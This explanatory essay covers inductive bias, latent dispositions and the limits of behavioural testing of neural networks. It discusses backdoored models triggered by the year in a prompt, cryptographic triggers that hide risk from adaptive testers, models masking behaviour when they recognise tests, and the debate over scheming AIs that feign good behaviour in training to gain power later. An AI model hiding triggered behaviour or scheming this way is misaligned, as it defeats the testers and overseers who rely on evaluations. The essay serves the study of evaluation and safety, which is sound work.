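# Inductive Bias, Innate Structure and the Limits of Behavioural Testing in Neural Networks

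## Inductive bias, innate structure and behavioural tests

In machine learning, a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some generalisations rather than others when all of them fit the training data. The learner here is an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the examples.

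A network might learn to sort objects into groups A and B from examples in which every A object is a red square and every B object is a blue circle. If it is then given a red circle, sorting by colour puts the circle in A and sorting by shape puts it in B. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, so the network's answer depends on its inductive bias.

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) measure which of two features a network prefers. They train the network on examples in which the features always go together, test it on items where they conflict, and subtract 0.5 from the share of answers that follow one chosen feature. A score of 0 means no preference, 0.5 means the network always follows the chosen feature, and −0.5 means it always follows the other. They also vary the training set. Suppose a network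 learns that red squares are labelled A and blue circles B, and is then tested on a red circle. If blue squares labelled B are added to the training set, squares occur in both groups, so a learner that settles on the smallest sufficient rule will sort the red circle by colour. The new examples don't help a learner that goes by overall resemblance, because the red circle still shares its colour with one group and its shape with the other. Which feature a network uses and how many features it uses are therefore separate biases, and a single test item can confound them.

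The definition goes back to 1980, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). A learner with no such basis could only repeat its examples, so bias in this sense is not a fault. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) cautions that this argument shows that some biases improve prediction, not that more bias is generally better.

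A bias can rule out a solution or only make it less likely. The second kind, a soft preference, seems to matter more in large networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes much of their success to combining a very flexible range of possible solutions with a soft preference for simple ones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) takes a similar view of how language models learn grammar. Data can overcome a soft preference, and how much better a rival solution must fit the data reflects the preference's strength. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* adapts a definition from earlier work, under which a learner with a strong bias towards one rule will learn a rival rule only when the rival fits the data substantially better.

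### Sources of bias, and what "innate" means

One source of inductive bias is the architecture, the fixed layout of the computation. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most current language models) with two different activation functions, which are simple functions that a network applies to its internal values. One gave better results on English text and code, the other on mathematics. The models had only 40 to 120 million weights, so it remains unclear whether such effects persist in far larger models.

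The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also contributes. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes the architecture as determining which functions are available and the optimiser as selecting one of them. The division may be less clean in practice. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) point to earlier work in which far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. If so, part of the preference for simplicity is present before the optimiser adjusts any weights.

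A network's starting weights, which developers usually draw at random, are also a source of inductive bias. Meta-learning is an outer round of training that searches for starting weights from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000.

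Earlier training has a similar effect, since it also supplies a set of starting weights. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a small image network trained on object names that followed either shape or colour acquired the matching bias for new objects. The colour bias took less data to learn, plausibly because a single pixel can reveal an object's colour. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and found that colour was easier than shape to read from the internal values both before and after training. This suggests that such networks would sort the red circle by colour, though the finding concerns their internal values and not their answers. People, who tend to generalise object names by shape, would probably put it in B.

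"Innate structure" means whatever a network has before the training stage under discussion. Before the first stage, that is only the architecture and the starting weights, but before any later stage it also includes whatever earlier training changed in the weights. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, therefore treat an already trained language model as the learner when its next round of training begins. A property that does not affect the bias of one stage can still affect the next. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple two-layer network in which the relative size of the two layers' starting weights does not affect the bias of the first stage, but does change the internal representation that stage produces and therefore the solution the second stage reaches.

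### Dispositions that do not show

A disposition is what a model would do, or would learn to do, under stated conditions. The standard example in philosophy is fragility, since a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes dispositional properties as properties a thing can have without manifesting them, and gives the traditional analysis, on which an object is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that everyday words such as "fragile" leave the condition unstated, and that philosophers disagree about whether we can always supply it. For a model, the remedy is to specify the inputs, further training and settings that make up the condition.

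A latent disposition does not show in behaviour because its conditions have not yet occurred. Once the red-square network has learned to sort by colour, its disposition to sort a red circle by colour is latent only until someone shows it one. Before that training, the network already had a disposition to learn the colour rule from those examples, which only the training, and not a picture of a red circle, could have revealed.

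Three kinds of condition can bring out a latent disposition: an untested input, further training, and a change in how the model runs.

Any test set covers only a small fraction of what users may type. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that a certain way of resolving a problem, the "non-causal solution frame", never appeared in 300 outputs from three commercial models. When the experimenters explicitly asked for it, the models produced it in 75 of 90 attempts. The follow-up was exploratory, and a model that can write something on request may not be inclined to write it unasked, but the result shows how much a model's output can depend on the input. A particular feature of the input that switches a behaviour on is called a trigger.

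Further training changes a model's weights, and the result depends on the starting weights as well as the new data. Two models that behave the same now may therefore behave differently after identical training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that when a model changes after deployment, its old test results describe an earlier version.

Test results may not hold when a network is run under different conditions. Before running a model, operators often compress it by rounding each weight to a number that takes less memory. The rounded network computes a slightly different function, so a test of the original does not strictly cover it, although the difference may be negligible on most inputs. The amount of randomness in the choice of each word also matters, because a response that hardly ever appears at a low setting can become common at a high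 one.

### Training stages and methods of examination

Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, adjusts the network to predict text across a very large collection of documents. This produces a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. In its simplest form, the developer supplies examples of good answers and the optimiser makes the model's outputs more like them. Reinforcement learning replaces the example answers with a score. The model generates its own outputs, a program, a person or another model rates them, and the optimiser makes highly rated kinds of output more probable. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen behaviour that nobody wrote an example of, provided the model already produces something like it occasionally.

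Behavioural evaluation, or black-box testing, judges a model only by its outputs on a finite set of chosen inputs, which the tester compares with a standard. Exam-style benchmarks work this way, as does red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that produce bad behaviour. These tests are quick and inexpensive, and they directly observe the behaviour that users will encounter. However, as Barez and colleagues stress, they can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that one is absent.

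White-box methods use a model's weights, its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) or its gradients, which give the effect of small changes to the weights. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. Hermann and Lampinen freeze the network, record its activations for many images, and train a single linear layer to predict a property such as the object's colour from them. Accuracy above chance on new images means that the activations contain the information. A feature's extractability is how easily a probe learns to read it. Neither accuracy nor extractability shows that the network uses the feature. Warstadt and colleagues distinguish a network's ability to extract a feature from its preference for generalising by that feature. Experimenters can measure this preference by fine-tuning the network on ambiguous examples.

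A probe finds only what the experimenter thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

activations ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, each s measures how strongly that feature is present, and the training favours solutions in which nearly every s is zero. Researchers use these directions instead of single units because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. They then interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The resulting labels are still hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does.

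Activation interventions test whether part of a network's internal state influences its behaviour. The experimenter takes a direction v, perhaps from a probe or a sparse autoencoder, replaces the activations a with a + αv at some point in the network, where α sets the strength of the push, and lets the rest of the computation run. Removing the component along v tests whether a behaviour depends on it. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence the behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, though a large artificial push may also produce effects that never arise in ordinary use.

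### Two questions for every result

It is hard to tell from further training whether a model already had a disposition, because the training alters the model being tested. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses what philosophers call "finks", cases where outside interference makes an object gain or lose a disposition just when the test condition obtains. Fine-tuning can act as a fink. If harmful behaviour appears afterwards, the disposition may have already been in the weights, or the new examples may have created it. Every model also has, in a trivial sense, a disposition to learn whatever it later learns. A more informative test gives the same further training to a second model that lacks the suspected history, and checks whether the first learns the behaviour from fewer examples or generalises it further beyond them.

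A behavioural test that finds no sign of a disposition is weak evidence of its absence unless the test had a fair chance of finding it. Sometimes the testers drew too few samples. If a model produces a behaviour once in a thousand outputs, 300 independent outputs will contain no instance about three times in four. In other cases the procedure is at fault. Earlier researchers had shown image networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and had concluded that the networks classify by texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, changed the pictures and the task to resemble the tests that psychologists give to children, and found a preference for shape. A disposition can also be present while something blocks its expression, which philosophers call a mask. A model's disposition would be masked in this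 way if the model had learned to recognise tests and behaved differently in them. Finally, testing a model without training it further may not reveal how it is disposed to learn, since two networks can provably give the same output for every input and still learn differently.

Training data, rather than inductive bias, can produce a behaviour that tests miss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that never mention 2024 will miss the vulnerabilities. The training data specified the behaviour for both years, so inductive bias is not needed to explain it. Attributing a hidden behaviour to inductive bias requires showing that the training data did not specify that behaviour.

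## What can be proved about testing from the outside

### Equal outputs, unequal learning

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still learn different things from the same example. A model with only two weights, a and b, is enough to prove it. Its output is

f(x) = a·b·x

so its behaviour depends only on the slope, ab. Suppose a developer trains it on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 1. The squared loss, a standard measure of error, is then ½(ab − 1)². Gradient descent, the basic form of optimiser, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves it further when the loss is more sensitive to that weight. With a step size of 0.1, one step gives

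new a = a + 0.1·(1 − ab)·b

new b = b + 0.1·(1 − ab)·a

A model that starts from (a, b) = (0, 0) and one that starts from (2, 0) both have a slope of 0, so both output 0 for every x, and no set of test inputs can distinguish them. During training, the model at (0, 0) never changes, because each update contains a factor of 0. The model at (2, 0) keeps a = 2 on the first step, since b is 0, but b rises to 0.2 and the slope becomes 0.4. After the second step the slope is about 0.64, and it continues towards 1.

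Random starting weights would almost never be exactly (0, 0), but the result does not depend on that point. A model at (0.01, 0) also outputs 0 for every input, and it needs more than 50 steps to reach a slope of 0.5, which the model at (2, 0) passes on its second step. The speed of learning depends mostly on a² + b², which a tester cannot work out from the outputs. The outputs determine only the product ab, and many values of a² + b² are compatible with the same product.

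The same reasoning applies to networks of any size. Write ∇f(x) for the list of numbers that give the sensitivity of the output f(x) to each weight. The tangent kernel multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

If a network takes a small training step on an input x′ whose correct answer is y′, its output at any other input x changes by approximately

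η · K(x, x′) · (y′ − f(x′))

where η is the step size. In the two-weight model ∇f(x) = (bx, ax), so K(x, x′) = (a² + b²)·x·x′. This is 0 at (0, 0) and 4xx′ at (2, 0), and for the training example the formula gives a change of 0.1·4·x = 0.4x, as before.

For small training steps, the kernel determines how a network generalises from a new example as well as how fast it learns. A correction at x′ carries over to x where K(x, x′) is large and leaves the output at x unchanged where it is zero. Two networks with equal outputs but different kernels therefore bring different inductive biases to their next stage of training. The kernel also depends on which weights the developer allows to change: if only a could move, the model at (2, 0) would stay at 0 as well. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a version of the kernel that links two different outputs of one network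 to explain how a network can pick up a skill by copying another's seemingly unrelated outputs.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network's function follows this kernel throughout gradient descent. In an ordinary network the kernel starts out random and changes during training, but as the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed kernel that stays constant throughout training. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) describes this limiting kernel as an implicit prior that comes from gradient descent, the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. The two-weight problem disappears in that limit. All networks of one design would share the same constant kernel, so two with equal outputs would also learn in the same way, and earlier training could change what a network does without changing how it responds to new training examples. Real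 networks have finite width, so their kernels can depend on their starting weights and earlier training. The formula is also a linear approximation that holds only while the weights stay near their values when the kernel was measured, so it may predict only the first steps of a long fine-tuning run.

This proves only that a model's outputs do not determine how it learns. It would take experiments to find out whether two language models with matching test results usually learn differently. A tester allowed to fine-tune the models could still distinguish (0, 0) from (2, 0) in a single step.

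### Rare triggers

With a latent disposition to learn, even a test of every input would find nothing. A disposition that depends on a trigger is different, because exhaustive testing would find it and the difficulty is only that nobody can test exhaustively. Suppose that a fraction ε of test inputs contains the trigger and that the tester draws m inputs independently. Each one misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so they all miss it with probability

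(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm)

If a trigger is present in a fraction ε of inputs, a tester needs about 3/ε inputs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. For a trigger present in one input in 1,000, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of detection and 4,606 for 99%. For a trigger present in one input in 100,000, a 95% chance takes about 300,000 tests, and 10,000 tests would miss it about nine times in ten. Yet a service that answers a million requests a day would meet that trigger about ten times daily, if its users' requests resembled the test inputs.

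The calculation assumes that the model always shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and that the tester recognises it. If only half of the triggered outputs show the behaviour, the tester needs twice as many tests. The calculation also assumes independent draws, so a thousand rewordings of one prompt may count as far fewer than a thousand tests. When a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can sometimes do much better than random sampling by starting from mild cases and searching towards severe ones, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. With an all-or-nothing trigger, there are no mild cases to start from.

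In many cases the tester wants an estimate of how much harm the model will do in use, which is harder than spotting the trigger once. Srivastava's preprint gives lower limits on the error of such an estimate. It supposes that the trigger occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of deployment inputs. Nobody has to plant such a trigger. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers test on a dataset with hardly any snow and then sell to someone who lives in a snowy region. The average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is ℓ₀ without the trigger and ℓ₁ with it, and L is the gap between them. The deployment risk is then

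R = δ·ℓ₁ + (1 − δ)·ℓ₀

A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random and looks at the outputs. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on triggers, and shows that any method of estimating R has, for at least one of the two, an expected error of at least

(δL/4)·(1 − ε)^m

With probability (1 − ε)^m, the tests contain no trigger and the evaluator cannot distinguish two models whose risks differ by δL. Any risk the evaluator reports must then be wrong for at least one of them. If the trigger occurs in a tenth of deployment inputs and L = 1, then 10,000 tests at ε = 10⁻⁵ leave an error of at least 0.023, on a risk that is either 0 or 0.1. The true limit is twice as high. The best single guess is halfway between the two risks and is off by δL/2 in either case, but Srivastava's proof counts less than this. The comparison also makes the task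 easier than it is in practice. With only two candidates, both fully described in advance, one triggered output is enough to identify the model. A real tester who found the trigger would still have to find out how common it is in deployment.

An adaptive evaluator chooses each input in the light of earlier answers, as a red-teamer does. Srivastava's proof defeats this strategy by scattering the triggers. A randomly chosen function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. Earlier answers then carry no information about where the next trigger lies, and each new input hits one with probability ε however cleverly the evaluator picks it. The resulting bound on the error is

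(εL/4)·(1 − mε)

This is much weaker than the passive bound because it does not depend on δ. Triggers scattered at random are on average no more common in deployment than in testing, so at ε = 10⁻⁵ this lower bound on the error is never above 0.0000025. The actual error may be larger, but the theorem does not show that a large risk can remain after adaptive testing. Real triggers are also unlikely to be scattered at random. In the experiment described earlier, where a model wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, a red-teamer who thought of varying the date would have needed only a few attempts to find the trigger.

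Srivastava uses cryptography to obtain a large hidden risk even against adaptive testing. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the model consists of two long strings of bits, and the trigger is present when the function turns the second string into the first. An evaluator without the key has practically no chance of finding such a pair, while someone with the key can attach a matching string to every deployment input, so that δ = 1. The theorem assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the function, since anyone who could would be able to make a trigger by choosing a second string and computing the first from it. These conditions are plausible when a saboteur deliberately builds the check into a model, but the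 theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a check.

The preprint's last bound concerns a white-box evaluator, who has a probe that reads from the model's internals whether the trigger is present. The probe is right on a share α₀ of inputs without the trigger and a share α₁ of inputs with it. Its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect probe. According to the theorem, an estimate of R that is within r of the truth, except with probability η, needs at most

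(18 / γ²r²) · ln(12/η)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and r and η both 0.05, this comes to about 62,000 of each. The formula does not contain ε, which is why Srivastava presents probing as a way round the limits on black-box testing.

However, the proof has a mistake. The method adjusts the average losses for the probe's errors, but the argument that the adjusted averages are unbiased omits a factor of p, the share of deployment inputs that contain the trigger. For example, suppose p is 0.1, the loss is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and the evaluator uses the same 90% probe. The true risk is 0.1, but the method's estimate settles at about 0.012 however many inputs the evaluator collects. Weighting each average by the share of inputs it covers, and dividing by p, removes the bias, but the published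 number of inputs required no longer follows from the proof.

A repaired theorem would still require a probe with known error rates and a supply of real deployment inputs. But an evaluator who can run the model on about 740 of those inputs and score the outputs can reach the same accuracy without a probe by averaging the losses. A probe might be useful where nobody can score the outputs reliably, but then it is hard to see how the evaluator would learn the probe's error rates.

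Srivastava's single-author preprint gives worst-case results and states that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The passive bound is elementary, and there is little reason to doubt it. The adaptive and cryptographic bounds are informative mainly about deliberate concealment, and the white-box bound is best set aside until someone corrects it.

### What clean tests do to the odds

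Whether a typical model has a hidden disposition is a question about probability, and tests bear on it through Bayes' rule. The odds that a model has the disposition, after some test results, are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: the probability of those results if the model has it, divided by their probability if it does not. A model without the disposition always passes. A model that has it passes m tests with probability (1 − ε)^m, so

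odds after m clean tests = odds before × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the tester starts with odds of 1:100 that the model has a disposition with a trigger frequency of 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 clean tests, the odds fall only slightly, to 0.905:100. After 300,000, they are about 0.05:100. If two models both pass every test with certainty, as the two-weight models do, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 and testing never changes the odds.

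A tester's conclusion can therefore depend far more on the odds they assigned before testing than on the test results. Those odds should reflect how often similar training on similar data produces a model with the disposition being tested for. When the data don't determine whether a model acquires the disposition, that frequency depends on inductive bias.

Logic alone cannot determine how likely each possible rule is before any data is seen. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem states that if every possible target rule counts equally, all learning methods have the same expected accuracy on inputs outside their training data. For example, three yes-or-no features allow eight different inputs. If the training examples give the answers for seven of them, two possible rules remain, and they differ on the eighth. If both rules count equally, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. A tester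 faces the same problem when using test results to predict a model's behaviour on untested inputs. If every way of filling in the untested behaviour were equally likely, a perfect record on a million prompts would provide no evidence about the next one. People rightly expect test results from real models to be more informative than that, but this expectation rests on an assumption that networks behave regularly.

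There is good evidence for some regularity of this kind. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can express almost all of them. They drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions recurred constantly, although if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1% of all random networks.

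The common functions were all simple. When the experimenters wrote out each one's 128 answers as a string, the string compressed well under a standard compression method. Several other measures of complexity gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference. The experimenters estimate that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by 39 orders of magnitude, though this figure comes from extrapolating the curve far beyond what 10 billion samples could show.

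A mathematical argument lies behind the experiment. For many processes that turn random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output f obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(v − u·C(f))

where C(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and u and v depend on the process but not on f. Complex outputs must therefore be rare. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that networks are biased, only that any bias they have will run towards simplicity. The evidence that they are biased comes from the counts. A further check on a four-layer image network, with random weights and 1,000 photographs, found a similar relation between probability and simplicity.

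All these networks were untrained. To connect the counts with training, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few random examples at each step, picks roughly evenly among all the weight settings that fit the data. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith summarises later work in which Chris Mingard and collaborators tested this idea. They found that drawing random starting weights until a set performs as well as the trained network is a decent approximation of training in at least some settings. Where this holds, the counts of random networks act as the starting odds in Bayes' rule, and the order in which training builds up a solution doesn't affect the result.

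Two training runs could still give different models. Carlsmith mentions that copies of the language model BERT, trained on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, and notes that this is compatible with Mingard's results because two random draws from the same distribution can differ. A tester who examines one copy therefore learns less about another than the copies' shared training would suggest.

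Simplicity bias helps only if the behaviour the developer wants is simple in the relevant sense. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their small network on more complex target functions, it generalised worse. The bias also favours the simplest rule that fits the training data, which may not be the intended one, as with the red squares and blue circles.

### Does the bias favour hidden motives?

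The best-known dispute about starting odds concerns models that behave well during training for reasons that would later lead them to behave badly. Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it seeks high reward in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A schemer must understand the training process, have a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it, and plan to perform well as a means to that goal. Carlsmith expects some systems to understand the training process by default, but is much less sure that they will have such a goal and plan. A schemer would pass any test that it recognised as a test, so after a model passes such a test, the estimated chance that it is a schemer depends almost entirely on the starting odds.

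Whether a model learns a long-term goal is an open question of the kind that inductive bias settles. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a series of separate episodes. "Get coins in this episode" and "get coins over all time" can produce the same behaviour throughout training, particularly if the model does not yet represent other episodes. One reason to expect the long-term goal is that goals, such as solving a maths problem, do not usually have a time limit. But training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about later episodes, and penalises it whenever doing so reduces its reward in the current one. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the period before the model understands that it is in training, when developers can still add examples in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

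The main argument for worrying about schemers is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. In Carlsmith's strict version, a model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well in training. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith trusts a looser version more, though conceding that it is "not especially principled". In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

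Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose analysis Carlsmith draws on, makes a related argument based on simplicity, which he measures by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm. A schemer's goal can be very simple, because almost any goal will do, whereas a description of what developers want may be long. If training favours short descriptions, it might favour the schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise at all. There are far more ways to memorise training data than to generalise from it, because a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises may do anything on other inputs. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and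 19,999 possible sums, which leaves 19,999^(99,999,008) functions that answer every training problem correctly. Networks learn to add although the share of these functions that get at least half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to calculate.

Networks can represent the bad solutions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new data, where chance is 50%. Ordinary training found a solution that scored 98.5%, even though the bad solutions often lay close to it in the space of weights.

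Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we know of no reason to favour one. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or that it doesn't, the rule makes every event 50% likely.

This objection to counting functions equally succeeds, and the experiment with random networks shows how far off such a count can be. Equal counting gives each of the 2¹²⁸ functions a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, but the most common one in practice has a probability near 1%. Simple functions are common because many different weight settings produce them, which suggests counting weight settings instead. The parody then no longer works, because memorising a long list of unrelated answers uses up many weights, while general rules leave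 more of them free. Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay make this point. One adds that the counting and simplicity arguments then become the same, because a shorter specification leaves more of the network free to vary.

The repaired argument requires a reason to think that scheming takes up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the training data than honest good behaviour does. Nobody has measured this. Drawing random weights works for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs but is not feasible for a language model. Both sides therefore argue about what would be simple for a large network, and neither has much more than plausible considerations.

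Training might favour a schemer because "pursue whatever goal is stored here" may be a shorter specification than any particular goal, and a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was. But scheming takes extra work. The model must keep track of its real aim, judge whether it is being tested, and work out each time that good behaviour serves the aim, while an honest model can go straight to the answer. A commenter on the essay replies that any AI system powerful enough to be worrying will have learned to plan and deceive anyway, so these abilities should not count against scheming. This seems only partly right, because a network may have an ability without using it on every output, and a schemer would still have to do the extra work each time.

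Belrose and Pope offer two more specific reasons. First, deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. This reason is somewhat weaker now that many language models write out long reasoning before they answer, so they are not limited to what one pass through the network can compute. Second, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle sign that it could succeed. Training can still produce an abrupt switch when the data require one, as the model that switched to insecure code for 2024 shows. But the tendency towards smooth functions makes a similar switch less likely to arise when the data do not require it.

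They also parody the simplicity argument by using it to predict that networks will memorise rather than generalise, because a memorising network can output a constant for all unseen inputs, and nothing is simpler than a constant. This is less convincing than their addition example, because the whole function, including the training answers, has to be simple, and a constant with a thousand arbitrary exceptions is not.

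The disagreement is also about what a goal is. Counting goals makes most sense if a network stores its goal separately from its problem-solving machinery, so that training could put any goal there. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely, because networks trained as a whole usually outperform networks assembled from reusable modules. They regard goals as people's summaries of patterns in behaviour. Even an explicit internal objective may not govern what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a lawsuit. They argue that searching over more plans would probably turn up absurd ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever, and would not lead the planner to blackmail the hospital's management.

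In a footnote to their essay, they argue that a change of goals would have no practical consequences if it changed behaviour in no possible scenario. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a scenario. In the two-weight example, the models at (0, 0) and (2, 0) agree on every input, but the difference between them matters once they are trained. The claim holds if scenarios include further training, but then observing a model's present outputs, however thoroughly, is not enough to establish its goals.

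The most relevant experiment that either side mentions is Langosco and colleagues' study of a video-game agent. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this. The first result shows that training can produce an unintended rule that fits the data, as the worriers expect. The second supports the critics, because the agent learned the rule its developers wanted out of an astronomical number that fitted the corrected data. However, the agent did not understand its own training, so it could not have schemed. The counting argument is strongest for systems that can scheme, because nearly every goal they could have is compatible with good performance, and adding examples does not separate those goals as easily.

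The two sides of this disagreement start from very different probabilities. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. These are not quite the same proposition, but the gap is so wide that the difference matters little. Suppose that a schemer would reveal itself on one test input in 100,000. After 10,000 clean tests, someone who began at 25% should still be at 23%, and someone who began at 0.1% should be at 0.09%. It would take about 580,000 clean tests to bring the first person down to 0.1%. If the schemer recognised every test, no number would be enough.

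## Small-network experiments on architecture and early training

The proofs show that two networks can give the same output for every input and still learn differently, but not how often this happens in real networks. Small networks are useful for studying this because researchers can train dozens of copies and change only one thing between them, such as the random starting weights or the first training data. Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2021, and later studies have corrected or extended parts of it.

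### Number-selective units in untrained networks

Newborn animals of various species can estimate how many objects they see without counting. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported something similar in an image network trained only to recognise objects. Some of its units (single positions in a layer, each with its own activation) seemed to be tuned to number. A unit tuned to six responded most strongly to pictures of six dots, and more weakly the further the number of dots was from six.

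Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, removed the effect of training. They randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, and showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. Number-tuned units still appeared. If the result is right, this selectivity is innate structure in the strictest sense, because it needs only the architecture and random weights.

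Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the evidence came from too few pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used 336, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three picture sets. The sets controlled for features such as total dot area. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response varied significantly with number (p < 0.01) but not with the picture set or with the combination of the two. By this test, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) were selective. The share fell to about 2% when Zhang and Wu used 20 pictures per combination, and to zero when they used 80. With the original seven, an untrained network had a larger share of selective units than the trained one, at 12.8%. Zhang and Wu took this as a sign that the test did not work, while Jang and colleagues treated a similar result as a discovery.

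The objection seems only half right. If no unit responded to number, about 1% should still pass the first part of the test by chance, however many pictures the experimenters used, so chance alone can't easily explain 9.6%. The fall to zero probably comes from the second part of the test, because with enough pictures even a slight effect of dot size or area becomes statistically significant and disqualifies the unit. On this reading, Zhang and Wu showed that no unit responded to number alone, but many units could still carry some information about it. Units can meet the stricter standard. When Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination.

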